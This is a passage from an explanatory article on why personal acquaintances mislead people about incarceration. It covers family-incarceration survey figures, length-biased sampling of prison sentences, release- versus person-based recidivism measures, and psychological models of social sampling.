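Where people live seems to matter more than where they work. DiPrete and colleagues estimated overdispersion for prisoners at 12.6 among neighbors, 7.6 among people from clubs, schools and places of worship, 4.0 at work and 3.4 within the family. The figure for neighbors is very uncertain, but the order makes sense because prisoners come disproportionately from certain neighborhoods. A person on one street may know several prisoners while someone a few miles away knows none.

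Sociologists disagree about how much of this separation is racial. DiPrete and colleagues found that acquaintance networks divide people by religious attendance and political ideology about as sharply as by race. Barum Park reanalyzed the same data with a model that places all the groups in one social space, and found that race was the dominant divide. *Racial and Class Inequality in US Incarceration in the Early Twenty-First Century* reports that racial inequality in prison admissions has fallen this century while class inequality has risen sharply. An educated person's acquaintances may therefore be a less accurate guide to imprisonment than they were a generation ago.

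### Why nearly half of Americans have had a relative behind bars

An estimated 45% of American adults have had an immediate family member in prison or jail, which may seem hard to reconcile with the figures above. The estimate comes from the Family History of Incarceration Survey, which Enns and colleagues (2019) describe in *What Percentage of Americans Have Ever Had a Family Member Incarcerated?* In the summer of 2018, the research organization NORC contacted 11,992 members of a panel it had recruited by random sampling, and 4,041 answered.

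Enns and colleagues asked survey respondents whether any member of their immediate family had ever spent a night or longer in jail or prison. Immediate family meant parents, siblings and children, including step, foster and adoptive relatives, as well as the current spouse or partner and anyone with whom the respondent had a child. They also asked about the length of the longest stay, and used stays of more than a year as a rough proxy for prison.

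| Adults | Immediate relative held for a night or longer (95% interval) | Held for more than a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% (43–47) | 14% (13–15) |
| White | 42% (40–44) | 10% (9–12) |
| Hispanic | 48% (42–54) | 17% (13–21) |
| Black | 63% (57–68) | 31% (26–37) |
| Did not finish high school | 60% (52–68) | 23% (18–31) |
| College graduates | 30% (27–33) | 6% (5–8) |

Adults were more likely to have a sibling who had been behind bars (27%) than any other relative. When Enns and colleagues also counted extended relatives to whom respondents felt close, the share of adults with a relative who had been behind bars rose to 64%. Education protected Black families less than white ones. Among Black college graduates, 23% had an immediate relative who had spent more than a year behind bars, the same share as among white people who never finished high school.

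The 45% figure is much higher than the figures for current prisoners mostly because it includes short stays and past imprisonment. Leaving out stays of a year or less lowers it to 14%, which still includes relatives imprisoned at any time in their lives. A brother who spent 1995 and 1996 in prison counts in the 2018 survey, but a survey about current prisoners would have counted him only in those two years.

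People with fewer relatives are also less likely to have one who has been in jail or prison. In the same survey, 19% of adults said that they themselves had spent at least one night there. If each immediate relative independently had a 19% chance of having done so, a person with three such relatives would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.81³) of having at least one who had been in jail or prison. For a person with six, the chance would be 72%.

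Many people have more than three immediate relatives, so a figure as low as 45% suggests that incarceration clusters in certain families, although the figure is also lower because some of those relatives are young children. Other results from the survey support this. *Exposure to Family Member Incarceration and Adult Well-being in the United States* reports that 28% of people with an incarcerated immediate or extended relative had been incarcerated themselves, compared with 6% of everyone else.

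Youngmin Yi, one of the survey's designers, later counted the relatives instead of asking only whether there were any. White respondents had an average of 0.75 immediate family members who had ever been incarcerated, and Black respondents had 2.11, according to UMass Amherst. If these relatives were distributed at random, 53% of white and 88% of Black respondents would have at least one. The actual shares were 42% and 63%. Among those with any, the average was about 1.8 for white respondents and 3.3 for Black respondents. A yes-or-no question doesn't measure this difference, which is one reason *Racial Inequality in the Prevalence Degree* argues that such questions may understate racial inequality.

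The survey has two weaknesses that probably affect its estimates of relatives' incarceration less than its estimates of respondents' own. Only a third of the people NORC contacted took part, and weighting by age, race and education can't guarantee that the rest had similar experiences. NORC also couldn't interview people who were incarcerated at the time. Enns and colleagues therefore say their survey measures the incarceration of relatives better than that of respondents.

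The surveys about current prisoners are also getting old. The imprisonment rate has fallen since 2013, so fewer people probably know a current prisoner now than in 1998 or 2006. The share who have ever had a relative incarcerated can't fall as quickly, because it includes people whose relatives have since been released.

### Segregation, absence and concealment

A person may know of no prisoners because prisoners come from other social circles, because prison has cut off contact, or because nobody has told the person that someone they know is in prison. The first explanation mostly affects which people know prisoners, while the other two lower the average number of prisoners that people know of. This difference makes it possible to roughly distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

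Acquaintance is mutual, so the number of prisoners the average person knows depends on how many people each prisoner knows. US prisons held about 1.2 million men in 1998, when the country had about 280 million residents. If each man had known 750 people outside, the national average, and all 750 had known he was in prison, the average American would have known 3.2 men in prison. The average in the survey was 1.0, so only about 230 people knew the typical prisoner and knew he was in prison.

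If each acquaintance in prison was equally likely to go uncounted, the negative binomial model gives the share of people who would know no prisoner in each of four situations.

| Average number of prisoners known | Contact evenly spread | Contact as uneven as in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (prisoners as widely known as other people) | 4% | 57% |
| 1.0 (as in the survey) | 37% | 70% |

On these assumptions, uneven contact with prisoners is a larger cause than the low average number of prisoners people know. Uneven contact would leave 57% of people knowing no prisoner even if prisoners were as widely known as anyone else, while the low average would leave 37% knowing none if contact were even. The calculation is rough because prisoners may have had small networks before their arrest and respondents may forget people they know.

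The average number of prisoners people know is low partly because prisoners are away from their communities, and the definition of "knowing" increases this effect by requiring contact in the past two years. A former coworker doesn't count a man three years into a sentence unless the two have written, spoken or met in that period. The man still makes acquaintances, but most of the new ones are prisoners and guards. A telephone survey of households can't reach his fellow prisoners, who know more prisoners than anyone.

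Absence explains less well why people know no former prisoners, since former prisoners have returned to live and work among other people. By 2010, 3.1% of adults had been to prison, so among 600 randomly chosen adult acquaintances, about 19 would have been to prison. A person who can name only two may have a social circle with few former prisoners, or may know many more without knowing that they were imprisoned.

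DiPrete and colleagues call the second possibility a "transmission error," which occurs when someone knows a person but not the relevant fact about them. They expect such errors to make networks look more segregated than they are, because people hide a fact most carefully from those they expect to disapprove. A former prisoner might tell a friend who has also served time but not an employer. The employer would then conclude that former prisoners are rare, while the friend would conclude that they are common, even if both knew the same number. Imprisonment is harder to hide from relatives, which may be one reason why so many people report cases when asked about their family.

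According to a popular rule of thumb, anything people have a strong reason to hide must be many times more common than it looks. The direction is usually right for someone who judges by what acquaintances have disclosed. If the observer hears about a share v of the cases among their acquaintances, the apparent rate within that circle is v times the true rate. Since v can't exceed 1, hidden cases can only lower the apparent rate, though believing false rumors could raise it.

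But the rule doesn't give the size of the error. If an observer hears about nine in ten cases, the true rate in their circle is about 1.1 times the apparent one. If they hear about one in ten, it is ten times the apparent one. Both are consistent with a strong reason to hide. No single multiplier corrects everyone's impression, because v also differs between observers. A sister may know what a colleague doesn't. Concealment also doesn't guarantee that the rate an observer sees is below the national one. The barber next to the parole office could miss half of his customers' prison records and still see a rate above the town's.

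Comparing survey answers with official records does not reliably show how many former prisoners hide their past in a confidential survey. In the 2018 family survey, 3% of men (with an interval of 2% to 4%) said that their only or most recent stay behind bars had lasted a year or more. Prison records give an estimate that 5.6% of men had been to prison by 2010. The survey figure is nearly half lower, but the two figures measure different things, since the survey figure covers only the latest stay and the records estimate covers any past imprisonment.

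However, much of that gap could have other causes. The survey left out men who were incarcerated at the time, and its question missed anyone whose long sentence came before a shorter stay. Some prison stays last less than a year, and former prisoners are unusually hard for surveys to reach. Any of these could produce a shortfall even if every respondent told the truth.

The rule also doesn't apply to official prison counts, because prison records include a man whether or not his family tells the neighbors where he is. If the count shows that 360 in every 100,000 residents are serving prison sentences, that figure doesn't need to be raised to account for families who hide a relative's imprisonment.

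## Why contact with prisons overstates long sentences and repeat imprisonment

Prison officers, chaplains and prisoners may know hundreds of prisoners, but the prisoners they know aren't a random sample of the people courts send to prison. An officer has twenty times as many days to meet a man who serves twenty years as one who serves one year, and more chances to meet a man who comes back four times than one who never returns. Statisticians call it *length-biased sampling* when an observer is more likely to see cases that last longer or recur more often.

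### A prison with two kinds of sentence

Suppose a new prison admits 100 people a year, of whom 95 serve one year and five serve twenty. In its first year, it holds 95 short-term prisoners and five long-term ones. In its second year, 95 new short-term prisoners replace the first 95, while five more long-term prisoners join the first five. The long-term group grows by five a year until it reaches 100 in the twentieth year. After that, five long-term prisoners leave and five arrive each year.

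The prison now holds 95 short-term and 100 long-term prisoners, so long-term prisoners make up 51% of the people inside, though they are only 5% of the people admitted. An officer who asked every prisoner about their sentence would get an average of 10.7 years, while the average for people admitted is 1.95 years.

To get the general formula, let f(x) be the density of stays of x years among the people admitted (roughly, the share who stay that long), and let μ be their average stay. Someone who stays for x years is inside on x years' worth of days, so the chance of finding that person there on a random day is proportional to x. The density of stays among the people inside is therefore:

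x × f(x) / μ

Dividing by μ makes the shares add up to 1. The average of this new distribution is the mean of x² divided by μ. The mean of x² equals μ² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the stays, so:

average stay among people inside = μ + σ²/μ

In the imaginary prison, μ is 1.95 and σ² is about 17.1, so the second term adds 8.8 years. If everyone stayed equally long, σ² would be zero and the officer's average would be right.

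The bias depends on the variance, so it can change even when the average hardly does, and it can reverse a comparison. Elizabeth Wrigley-Field's *Length-Biased Sampling* (2017) gives an example from American families. Parents had the smallest families during the Great Depression and the largest during the postwar baby boom, yet children born in the Depression came from larger families on average than baby boomers did. Families in the Depression tended to be either very small or very large, and most children grew up in the large ones. Similarly, if courts gave more very short and very long sentences but the average stayed the same, the prison system could seem harsher to its officers.

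### Stock, inflow and average stay

The imaginary prison admits 100 people a year for an average of 1.95 years and holds 195. In any system that has settled down in this way:

stock = inflow × average stay

The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses this relationship in reverse to estimate how long people stay in jail. It divides the average daily population of 667,700 by the year's 7.9 million admissions and multiplies by the number of days in a year, which gives 31 days.

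Jails also provide a simple example of length bias. Women account for nearly a quarter of jail admissions but only 14% of the people in jail on a given day, because they stay for an average of 19 days and men stay for 35. An officer who estimated women's share of admissions from the occupied cells would guess too low, even after decades on the job.

Mueller counted 1,210,300 people in prison with sentences of more than a year at the end of 2023, and prisons had admitted 472,300 that year. Dividing the population by admissions, as before, gives an average stay of about 2.6 years. This assumes a steady state, in which admissions and lengths of stay have been constant for long enough that the number of people inside has stopped changing. If admissions had doubled a year ago, the population would not have caught up yet, and the division would give too short a stay. American prisons were not quite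 in a steady state in 2023, since admissions had fallen sharply in 2020 during the pandemic and the prison population was growing again.

Kaeble (2021), in *Time Served in State Prison, 2018*, measured time served directly and got a similar figure, an average of 2.7 years for people leaving state prisons. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, so their closeness is partly luck. Kaeble left out federal prisoners. She also counted only the first release from each sentence, which excludes people sent back to prison for breaking the conditions of their release, who tend to serve less time.

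Half of the people in Kaeble's data had served less than 1.3 years. The average was much higher because a small number had served very long terms. Weighting each group by its time served shows roughly whom a visitor to these prisons would meet.

| Time served before first release | Share of people released in 2018 | Estimated share of people inside on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 42% | 8% |
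| 1 to 2 years | 24% | 14% |
| 2 to 5 years | 22% | 26% |
| 5 to 10 years | 8% | 23% |
| 10 years or more | 4% | 29% |

The last column assumes a steady state and uses the midpoint of each of Kaeble's bands, with 30 years for people who had served 20 years or more. On these assumptions, the average stay among people inside is eight or nine years, about three times the average among people released. The share in the bottom row may well be too low, because someone who began a forty-year term in 1995 could not have finished it by 2018.

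People outside who know a current prisoner face the same bias, but losing touch with long-term prisoners reduces it. A man in the fifteenth year of his sentence could have been counted as "someone I know in prison" throughout those fifteen years, but many of his old friends will have lost touch with him. Officers see long-term prisoners every day, so their bias isn't reduced in this way.

### Piper Kerman's fellow prisoners

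Piper Kerman spent 13 months in federal prison. In her memoir, *Orange Is the New Black*, she several times expresses surprise at how long her fellow prisoners' sentences are. In *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, the computer scientist Allen Downey calculated how long the sentences around such a prisoner would seem because of length bias alone.

Downey started with a Federal Bureau of Prisons table of how many people were serving sentences in each of eight length bands in June 2019. Because the table counts people in prison at one time, it overrepresents long sentences, so he had to work backward to the sentences that courts hand out. He gave each prisoner a random sentence within the right band, assumed that everyone serves 85% of their sentence, and weighted each prisoner by 1 divided by the time served. The table doesn't give the shortest or longest sentences, so he assumed that the shortest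 was about a week, sentences short of life went up to 40 years, and a life sentence meant 40 to 60 years.

He then worked out whom Kerman was likely to meet. If a prisoner stays for x years and Kerman stays for y, their stays overlap when the prisoner arrives at any time from x years before Kerman arrives until the day Kerman leaves. That window is x + y years long, so the chance of an overlap is proportional to x + y. For a one-day visitor, y is almost zero, so the chance is roughly proportional to x. The longer the observer stays, the less the chance depends on x.

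| Group | Average sentence | Sentences under one year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sentenced | 3.6 years | About 45% |
| Prisoners whom a one-day visitor sees | Almost 13 years | Under 5% |
| Prisoners whom a 13-month prisoner meets | About 10 years | About 15% |

Because the weight is x + y, the 13-month prisoner's average is a weighted average of the visitor's average and the true average. The visitor's average of 13 years is weighted by the average time served, about three years, and the true average is weighted by the length of Kerman's own stay. Her 13 months therefore brought her average only about a quarter of the way from the visitor's to the true one. She would have had to stay for about 25 years to come within a year of the true average.

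The 3.6-year average is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on the shortest sentences. Only about 3% of the people in the federal table had sentences of less than a year, but after reweighting they make up almost half of everyone sentenced, since a one-week sentence counts about 50 times as much as a one-year sentence. Using a minimum of three months instead of a week raises the average to about 4.7 years. The calculation also assumes a steady state, although people serving 25-year sentences in 2019 had entered prison over more than two decades.

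An earlier version of the analysis, in Downey's *The Inspection Paradox is Everywhere*, used data from the US Sentencing Commission to estimate an average sentence of 121 months overall and 183 months among the people a random arrival would find inside. The visitor's average is then about one and a half times the true one, compared with three and a half times in the later version. In both versions, Kerman would have met disproportionately many people with long sentences, as must happen whenever stays vary in length, but the size of the excess depends on the data.

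Neither version accounts for how the federal system separates prisoners by sex and security level. Kerman met the women in particular prisons, and their sentences may have been longer or shorter than the federal average. Length bias would also have affected her impression of sentences within those prisons.

### Releases that end in a return and people who return

Repeat imprisonment causes a similar distortion, but it depends on the number of prison terms rather than the length of stay. Suppose a state releases 100 people every year. Fifty of them have finished the only term they will serve. The other 50 each serve five terms in total, so ten new people must join this group each year to keep its size steady. Forty of the 100 releases are followed by a return to prison, since everyone in the second group comes back except the ten finishing their fifth term. But of the 60 people who enter prison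 for the first time each year, only ten, or 17%, will return.

Most American statistics on return to prison are *release-based*: they follow everyone who leaves prison in a given year. A *person-based* figure counts each former prisoner once, however many times they have been released. *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison* (Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods using 13 years of records from 17 states. The release-based method gave the familiar result that about half return within three to five years, while the person-based method showed that about two in three never returned.

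William Rhodes, the lead researcher, compares the problem to surveying shoppers at a mall. Interviewers who stop people at random will meet a disproportionate number of frequent shoppers, so survey researchers give those shoppers less weight. With former prisoners weighted in the same way, 68% never returned to prison during the period, 20% returned once and 11% returned more than once.

Downey reproduced the correction from the study's published averages. Someone who serves k terms has k chances of appearing in a sample of releases, so he divided each group's share by k and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

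| Terms served (k) | Share of releases | Share divided by k | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51.0 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 13% | 4.3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 7% | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Repeat prisoners make up 49% of the sample of releases but, by Downey's calculation, only about 28% of the people. The study put the share at about 32%. A small difference is unsurprising because the study's researchers weighted individual records, while Downey had only rounded averages across the 17 states.

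Georgia's unusually long prison records let researchers test whether dividing by k is the right correction. In *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program*, Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2019) used records going back to 1971 to count the prison terms of 49,888 people who were born from 1965 to 1970 and had left a Georgia prison at least once. They also counted how often people of the same ages who left prison in each year from 2000 to 2005 had returned over the whole period. If the correction is right, multiplying the share of people released k times by k should predict their share of a typical year's releases.

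| Returns to prison | Share of people | Predicted share of releases | Actual share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| One | 20.4% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| Two | 10.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three | 6.2% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Four or more | 8.4% | 24.8% | 25.0% |

The prediction is never off by more than a percentage point. More than half of these people never returned to prison, but someone observing releases in a typical year would have found that about three quarters of those leaving were repeat prisoners.

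### How long the records need to be

The Georgia figures also cast some doubt on the claim that two in three people never return to prison, since only 54% of this group did not return. In Illinois, where records go back to 1989, 47% of imprisoned people born from 1972 to 1977 did not return.

The original 13-year window probably explains part of the difference. A man who left prison in 1992 and again in 2001 is a repeat prisoner, but records that begin in 2000 show only one term. Rhodes argues that two in three is close to the lifetime figure because few people return after many years outside. That is a good reason to think the window misses few later returns, but it doesn't account for terms served before the window opened. Georgia and Illinois may also differ from other states, and these birth cohorts were young adults while American prisons were growing fast, so their figures may not apply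 to everyone.

A short window also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out many people who rarely go to prison. In any short period, someone who enters prison once every two years on average is ten times as likely to appear in the records as someone who enters once every 20 years. Over 13 years, the person who enters less often has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once (1 − e^(−13/20)), and the other is almost certain to appear. The frequent entrant is still about twice as likely to be included, so a person-based sample from a 13-year window contains too many people who return often.

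The 2019 report by Rhodes and colleagues extended the follow-up period to 15 years in 16 states. Of the people released in 2000, 57% had returned by 2014, compared with 35% after weighting. The records include only returns of more than 30 days to prisons in the same state, so both figures somewhat understate how many people returned to any prison for any length of time.

There is strong evidence that release-based figures greatly overstate the share of people who ever return to prison, but much weaker evidence for the exact lifetime share. Wrigley-Field states that just one third of people ever released will return "over their whole lifetime," but a 13-year window is too short to support that claim. In some states the true share may be about half.

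### What release-based figures are good for

Release-based figures correctly measure the share of releases that are followed by a return to prison. Planners need this figure because a parole office has to supervise everyone who leaves prison this year, including people who return often. In the imaginary state with 100 releases a year, officials who planned for 17 returns because only 17% of people ever come back would be 23 beds short. Rhodes and colleagues recommend the release-based method for planning supervision and for testing programs that prisoners take part in before release, and the person-based method for finding out how many people cycle through the system.

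The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) followed people from their release. Within five years, 46% were back in prison and police had arrested 71%. The figure for returns to prison comes from only 21 of the 34 states (LexBlog, 2021, quoting the report). The 2012 group was still the newest available for a national follow-up at the start of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Introducing the Recidivism Patterns Explorer (RPE), the redesigned PRAT* (2026).

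Return rates are higher over longer follow-ups. Clarke's *Justice Department Releases Ten-Year Recidivism Study* reports that 62% of people released from state prisons in 2008 had returned within ten years. Returns may have become less common over time. The Council on Criminal Justice calculates that the share who return within three years fell from about 50% for people released in 2005 to 39% for those released in 2012. But the Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Recidivism and Reentry*, warns against comparing its studies directly, because the states covered, the quality of the records and the prison population changed.

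Many people mistakenly read such figures as describing all former prisoners. Kalra, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Different Sampling Methods Paint Vastly Different Pictures of Recidivism* that this mistake has distorted debates about how long a criminal record should count against someone. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) gives two examples of it, from a federal public health program and the *Harvard Political Review*. An employer who applies a 50% return rate to an applicant who left prison eight years ago makes a further mistake, because the applicant has already stayed out through the years in which most returns happen.

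Constant admissions and releases don't guarantee that the two methods agree, though the National Academies also suggest that the results may be similar when a prison system's numbers have been constant for a long time. The imaginary state releases the same mix of people every year, and its two rates are still 40% and 17%. The rates would match if everyone had the same chance of returning after each release, because no group would then be overrepresented among the releases.

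### The clinician's illusion

Doctors can be misled in the same way about illnesses that last much longer in some patients than in others. Clinicians and researchers have long disagreed about the outlook for people with schizophrenia, alcoholism or opiate addiction, partly because they see different patients. Clinicians treat people who are ill now, while researchers more often try to study everyone who has ever fallen ill. Psychiatric researchers call it the *clinician's illusion* when clinicians judge everyone who falls ill by the patients they treat.

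Suppose, using the numbers from the imaginary prison, that 100 people a year develop an illness, of whom 95 recover after a year and five stay ill for twenty. Just over half of the patients on a doctor's list at any time are then long-term cases. A doctor who judges by those patients might tell a new one that the chance of recovering within a year is about even, when it is 95%. The doctor won't discover the mistake through experience, because patients who recover stop coming. Prison staff have the same problem, because they rarely hear from former prisoners who stay out.

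Staff impressions also depend on where they work. An officer who books new arrivals meets people in proportion to how often they enter prison, while an officer on a cell block meets them in proportion to the total time they spend inside. People who return for breaking the conditions of their release usually serve less time than people with new sentences, so they make up a larger share of admissions than of the prison population on a given day. The National Academies report that such violations accounted for about a third of prison admissions from the late 1990s to 2011. In a 2016 survey, 14% of prisoners said they had been on parole at the time of the event that led to their imprisonment. The two figures come from different years and use different definitions, but the gap is in the expected direction. The booking officer is likely to overestimate how many people return to prison, and the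 cell-block officer how long people stay there.

Length bias can also make an outlook seem too good, as in Wrigley-Field's example of cancer screening. A slow-growing tumor spends longer at the stage where a test can find it but the patient has no symptoms, so screening finds disproportionately many slow-growing tumors. Patients whose cancer was found by screening would live longer on average than other cancer patients even if screening saved no lives.

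Researchers can avoid the illusion by listing everyone who falls ill in a certain period and following all of them, including those who recover and never see a doctor again. A prison officer could similarly track everyone who arrives for the first time in a given month. Within two or three years, the officer would have a fair idea of how long most people stay. Finding out how many return would take much longer and require records from other prisons.

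## How people turn acquaintances into a guess about the population

To estimate the imprisonment rate from acquaintances, a person has to think of some of them, work out how many have been to prison, and decide how well they represent everyone else. Each step can add to the error that selection has already caused. Psychologists agree that people's guesses about populations are often far off, but disagree about how much of the error comes from whom people know and how much from the way they express an impression as a number.

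### From availability to social sampling

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. Someone who quickly thinks of three divorced friends will conclude that divorce is common. The shortcut often works, because people usually know more examples of common things, but it misleads when examples come to mind easily for another reason, such as being recent or shocking.

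*Social sampling* models explain how a person gets from examples to a percentage, which availability does not. In these models, a person recalls people they know, counts those with the trait, and extrapolates to the population. *Does Social Sampling Differ Between Online and Offline Contacts?* (Hecht, Pachur and Schulze, 2022) cites two earlier studies that found little sign that people also use cases from the news to judge how common risks are.

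Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, proposed a model with a single adjustable number. People start with the share of their social circle in each category, such as each of seven income levels, and then move every share toward the average share:

estimate = average + s × (share of circle − average)

With seven categories, the average share per category is 100/7, or 14.3%. If 10% of a man's circle is at the lowest income level and s is 0.5, he will guess that 12.1% of the population is at that level. This smoothing could come from random errors of memory, from deliberately allowing for friends' resemblance to each other, or from initially assuming that all categories are equally common.

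Galesic and colleagues tested the model on 1,646 people from a representative panel of the Dutch population. Participants reported their own position on ten characteristics, including income, health problems and number of friends, and estimated what percentage of Dutch adults were at each of seven levels. Three months later, 1,416 of them made the same estimates for the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

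The model predicts that people will overestimate rare categories and underestimate common ones. Most people have few health problems, and participants exaggerated how many others were unwell, as predicted. For household wealth, where most people are near the bottom, they exaggerated how many others were rich. But a simpler model, in which everyone starts from the true distribution and adds random error, predicts the same thing.

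Only social sampling predicts that people in different positions will make different errors. Someone with many health problems probably knows more people with similar problems, and so should overestimate how many there are more than a healthy person does. People's guesses usually followed this pattern. With s fixed at 0.5 in advance, the social sampling model fitted worse-off people's guesses better than the simpler model did on all ten characteristics, and better-off people's guesses better on seven.

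In 2018, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, replaced the smoothing with two mental steps. People first set aside some of the acquaintances most like themselves, because they know that their circle contains too many of them. They then look for the trait among the rest, but they miss some cases. For a yes-or-no trait:

estimate = α × (cases among the remaining acquaintances / number of remaining acquaintances)

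Here α is the chance of recalling a case. Suppose 60% of a country votes for the red party, and a red voter has 72 red voters among her 100 acquaintances. She sets aside the ten people most like her, all red voters, which leaves 62 out of 90, or 69%. If α is 0.9, she recalls nine in ten of those red voters and guesses that 62% of the country votes red. A blue voter with 42 red voters among her 100 acquaintances sets aside ten blue voters instead and, with the same α, guesses 42%.

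Each voter thinks their own party is more popular than the other voter thinks it is, a pattern psychologists call *false consensus*. When the two voters' circles differ less, the pattern can reverse, which psychologists call *false uniqueness*. If the red voter knew 63 red voters and the blue voter knew 56, the same steps would lead the red voter to guess 53% for the red party and the blue voter to guess 56%.

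Galesic and colleagues asked 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten traits. They found false consensus for six traits in the United States and two in Germany, and false uniqueness for the others. False consensus tended to be stronger for traits where the social circles of people with and without the trait differed more, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.61 in the two countries. Ten traits per country are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but a simple desire to feel typical would not easily explain why false uniqueness was so common.

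In the Dutch data, participants whose social circles more closely resembled the country gave more accurate national estimates (correlation 0.30). Circle size was less strongly correlated with accuracy (0.19), as we would expect if meeting more people of the same kind does little to correct a biased sample.

### Searching outward and stopping early

In 2021, Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur proposed the *social-circle model*, which describes how people decide which of two things is more common. As Hecht and colleagues explain it, a person searches one circle at a time: themselves, their family, their friends and their acquaintances. After each circle, they compare how many examples of each thing they have found and stop if the difference is large enough, so they may answer without going through everyone they know.

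Suppose someone asks a man whether more adults have been to prison or served in the army. He has done neither, so he considers his family next. His uncle and his sister were soldiers and none of his relatives has been to prison, so he answers "the army" without considering his friends. Another person might want stronger evidence and continue to the next circle, or might think of friends before family. To capture these differences, the model gives each person a stopping threshold, which sets how much evidence they need, and each circle a weight, which affects how likely it is to be searched early.

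Hecht and colleagues tested the model on 138 British social media users. For each of 78 pairs of countries, participants chose the one that more UK residents visit. They then listed people they knew who had been to each country, and said whether they mostly saw each one in person or online. They chose correctly in 81% of pairs. Participants tended to name more visitors to the countries that more UK residents visit, so their acquaintances were a useful guide.

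The original model, which groups contacts into family, friends and acquaintances, best described about 30% of participants. A version that groups them into offline, mixed and online contacts best described another 36%. A model in which people count everyone they can recall best described 27%, and the remaining 7% seemed to be guessing. Most participants therefore seem to have stopped before counting everyone they could recall, though neither search order was clearly a better fit than the other.

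People who fitted the online-offline version gave the most weight to their own travels. Hecht and colleagues suggest that these people may have been correcting for possible bias in what they knew about online contacts. If so, their answers were not a simple count of everyone they knew. But the evidence for this discounting is thin, because the participants who relied most on their own travels also tended to be those whose travels pointed to the right answer.

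The models also made no prediction when a participant recalled the same number of visitors to each country, which happened in about a quarter of comparisons. Ties would be much more common in comparisons of two rare traits, because many people know nobody with either trait.

### What people see from different places in a network

Social sampling takes a person's social circle as given, while network models explain how the circles in a population fit together, and therefore which errors each group will make. In *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) built artificial networks by adding people one at a time. Each newcomer was more likely to link to people who already had many links. A homophily setting between 0 and 1 controlled how much newcomers preferred their own group, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

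A person's *perception bias* is the minority's share of that person's circle divided by its share of the population. When homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, was above 0.5, the minority was overrepresented in its own members' circles and underrepresented in those of the majority. Below 0.5, the reverse was true. Small minorities can have the largest biases. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its members know only each other, the group's share of their circles is ten times its share of the population.

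Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with surveys of about 100 people each in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Respondents said whether they had traits such as smoking, and estimated how common each trait was in their circle and in their country. In all three countries, false consensus was stronger among people whose circles were more similar to them, and the errors were proportionally larger for smaller minorities.

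The main exception was that respondents often overestimated small minorities even when the model predicted underestimates. Lee and colleagues suggest this happens because a guess can be far too high but can't fall below zero, so random errors don't cancel out.

Another weakness of the surveys is that the researchers calculated homophily from respondents' own descriptions of their circles. If smokers wrongly assume that their friends smoke, their circles will look more homophilous than they are, and their guesses about the national smoking rate may be too high for the same reason. The surveys can't separate this from a real effect of knowing many smokers.

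A small example shows who would make which error. Suppose that, as in the accountant's town, 100 of 1,000 adults (10%) have been to prison, and that everyone within a group has the same mix of acquaintances:

| | Each former prisoner | Each other resident |
|---|---|---|
| Former prisoners they know | 15 | 5 |
| Other residents they know | 45 | 95 |
| Share of acquaintances who have been to prison | 25% | 5% |
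| Perception bias | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers are consistent because acquaintance is mutual. If 100 former prisoners each know 45 of the 900 other residents, there are 4,500 links between the two groups, so those 900 residents know an average of five former prisoners each.

Averaging the whole town's impressions does not cancel out the two errors. If 100 people see a rate of 25% and 900 see 5%, the average impression is 7%. This is too low because former prisoners know fewer people (60 each, compared with 100) and so appear in fewer circles.

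Talking to each other doesn't fix the problem either. In Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, each simulated person repeatedly replaces their impression with the average impression of their acquaintances. If a is the share that former prisoners first see and b the share that other residents see, everyone in the town will eventually agree on:

b / (1 − a + b) = 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25%

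This is former prisoners' share of all links, 6,000 out of 96,000. The residents end up all agreeing on an estimate that is further from the truth than their original average.

Suppose instead that each former prisoner knew 100 people, of whom 55 had been to prison. Before they talked, former prisoners would guess 55% and everyone else 5%, but both the first average and the final consensus would be exactly 10%. Homophily makes individuals wrong, but the average is wrong only if one group knows more people than the other. In one simulation by Palermo and colleagues, two groups were equally large, but members of one had twice as many links within their own group. The average estimate of the less connected group's share of the population was about 37%.

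Palermo and colleagues also applied their method to the three-country surveys. It predicted respondents' average guesses slightly better than their circles alone did, scoring 4.0 rather than 4.8 on a measure of error that should be about 1 if a model is right. Both scores are well above 1, so something other than network structure probably also affects people's guesses.

### How well people know their own circle

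All these tests relied on people's descriptions of their own circles. Galesic and colleagues had some reason to trust those descriptions, because on average they matched the Dutch population better than participants' direct guesses about the country did. But the average could match well even if many participants were wrong about their own friends, because their errors could cancel out.

In *Socializing social sampling models*, Giese and Hoffmann checked such descriptions against the friends' own reports. They surveyed 108 of the 112 students who had just started a psychology degree at the University of Konstanz in 2018, and 104 of them again six months later. Students reported their own habits, such as drinking, studying and eating meat, estimated the same habits for their acquaintances and for the whole class, and marked which classmates they knew.

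The students were nearly as wrong about their acquaintances as about the class. In the first survey, they thought their acquaintances had 7.5 alcoholic drinks a week, while the acquaintances reported 5.6. For the class, the students guessed 7.7 and the true average was 5.3. Across all habits, students' beliefs about their acquaintances were only weakly related to what those acquaintances reported (median correlation 0.13). The beliefs were more closely related to the students' own habits (0.33), even after allowing for friends' tendency to be alike.

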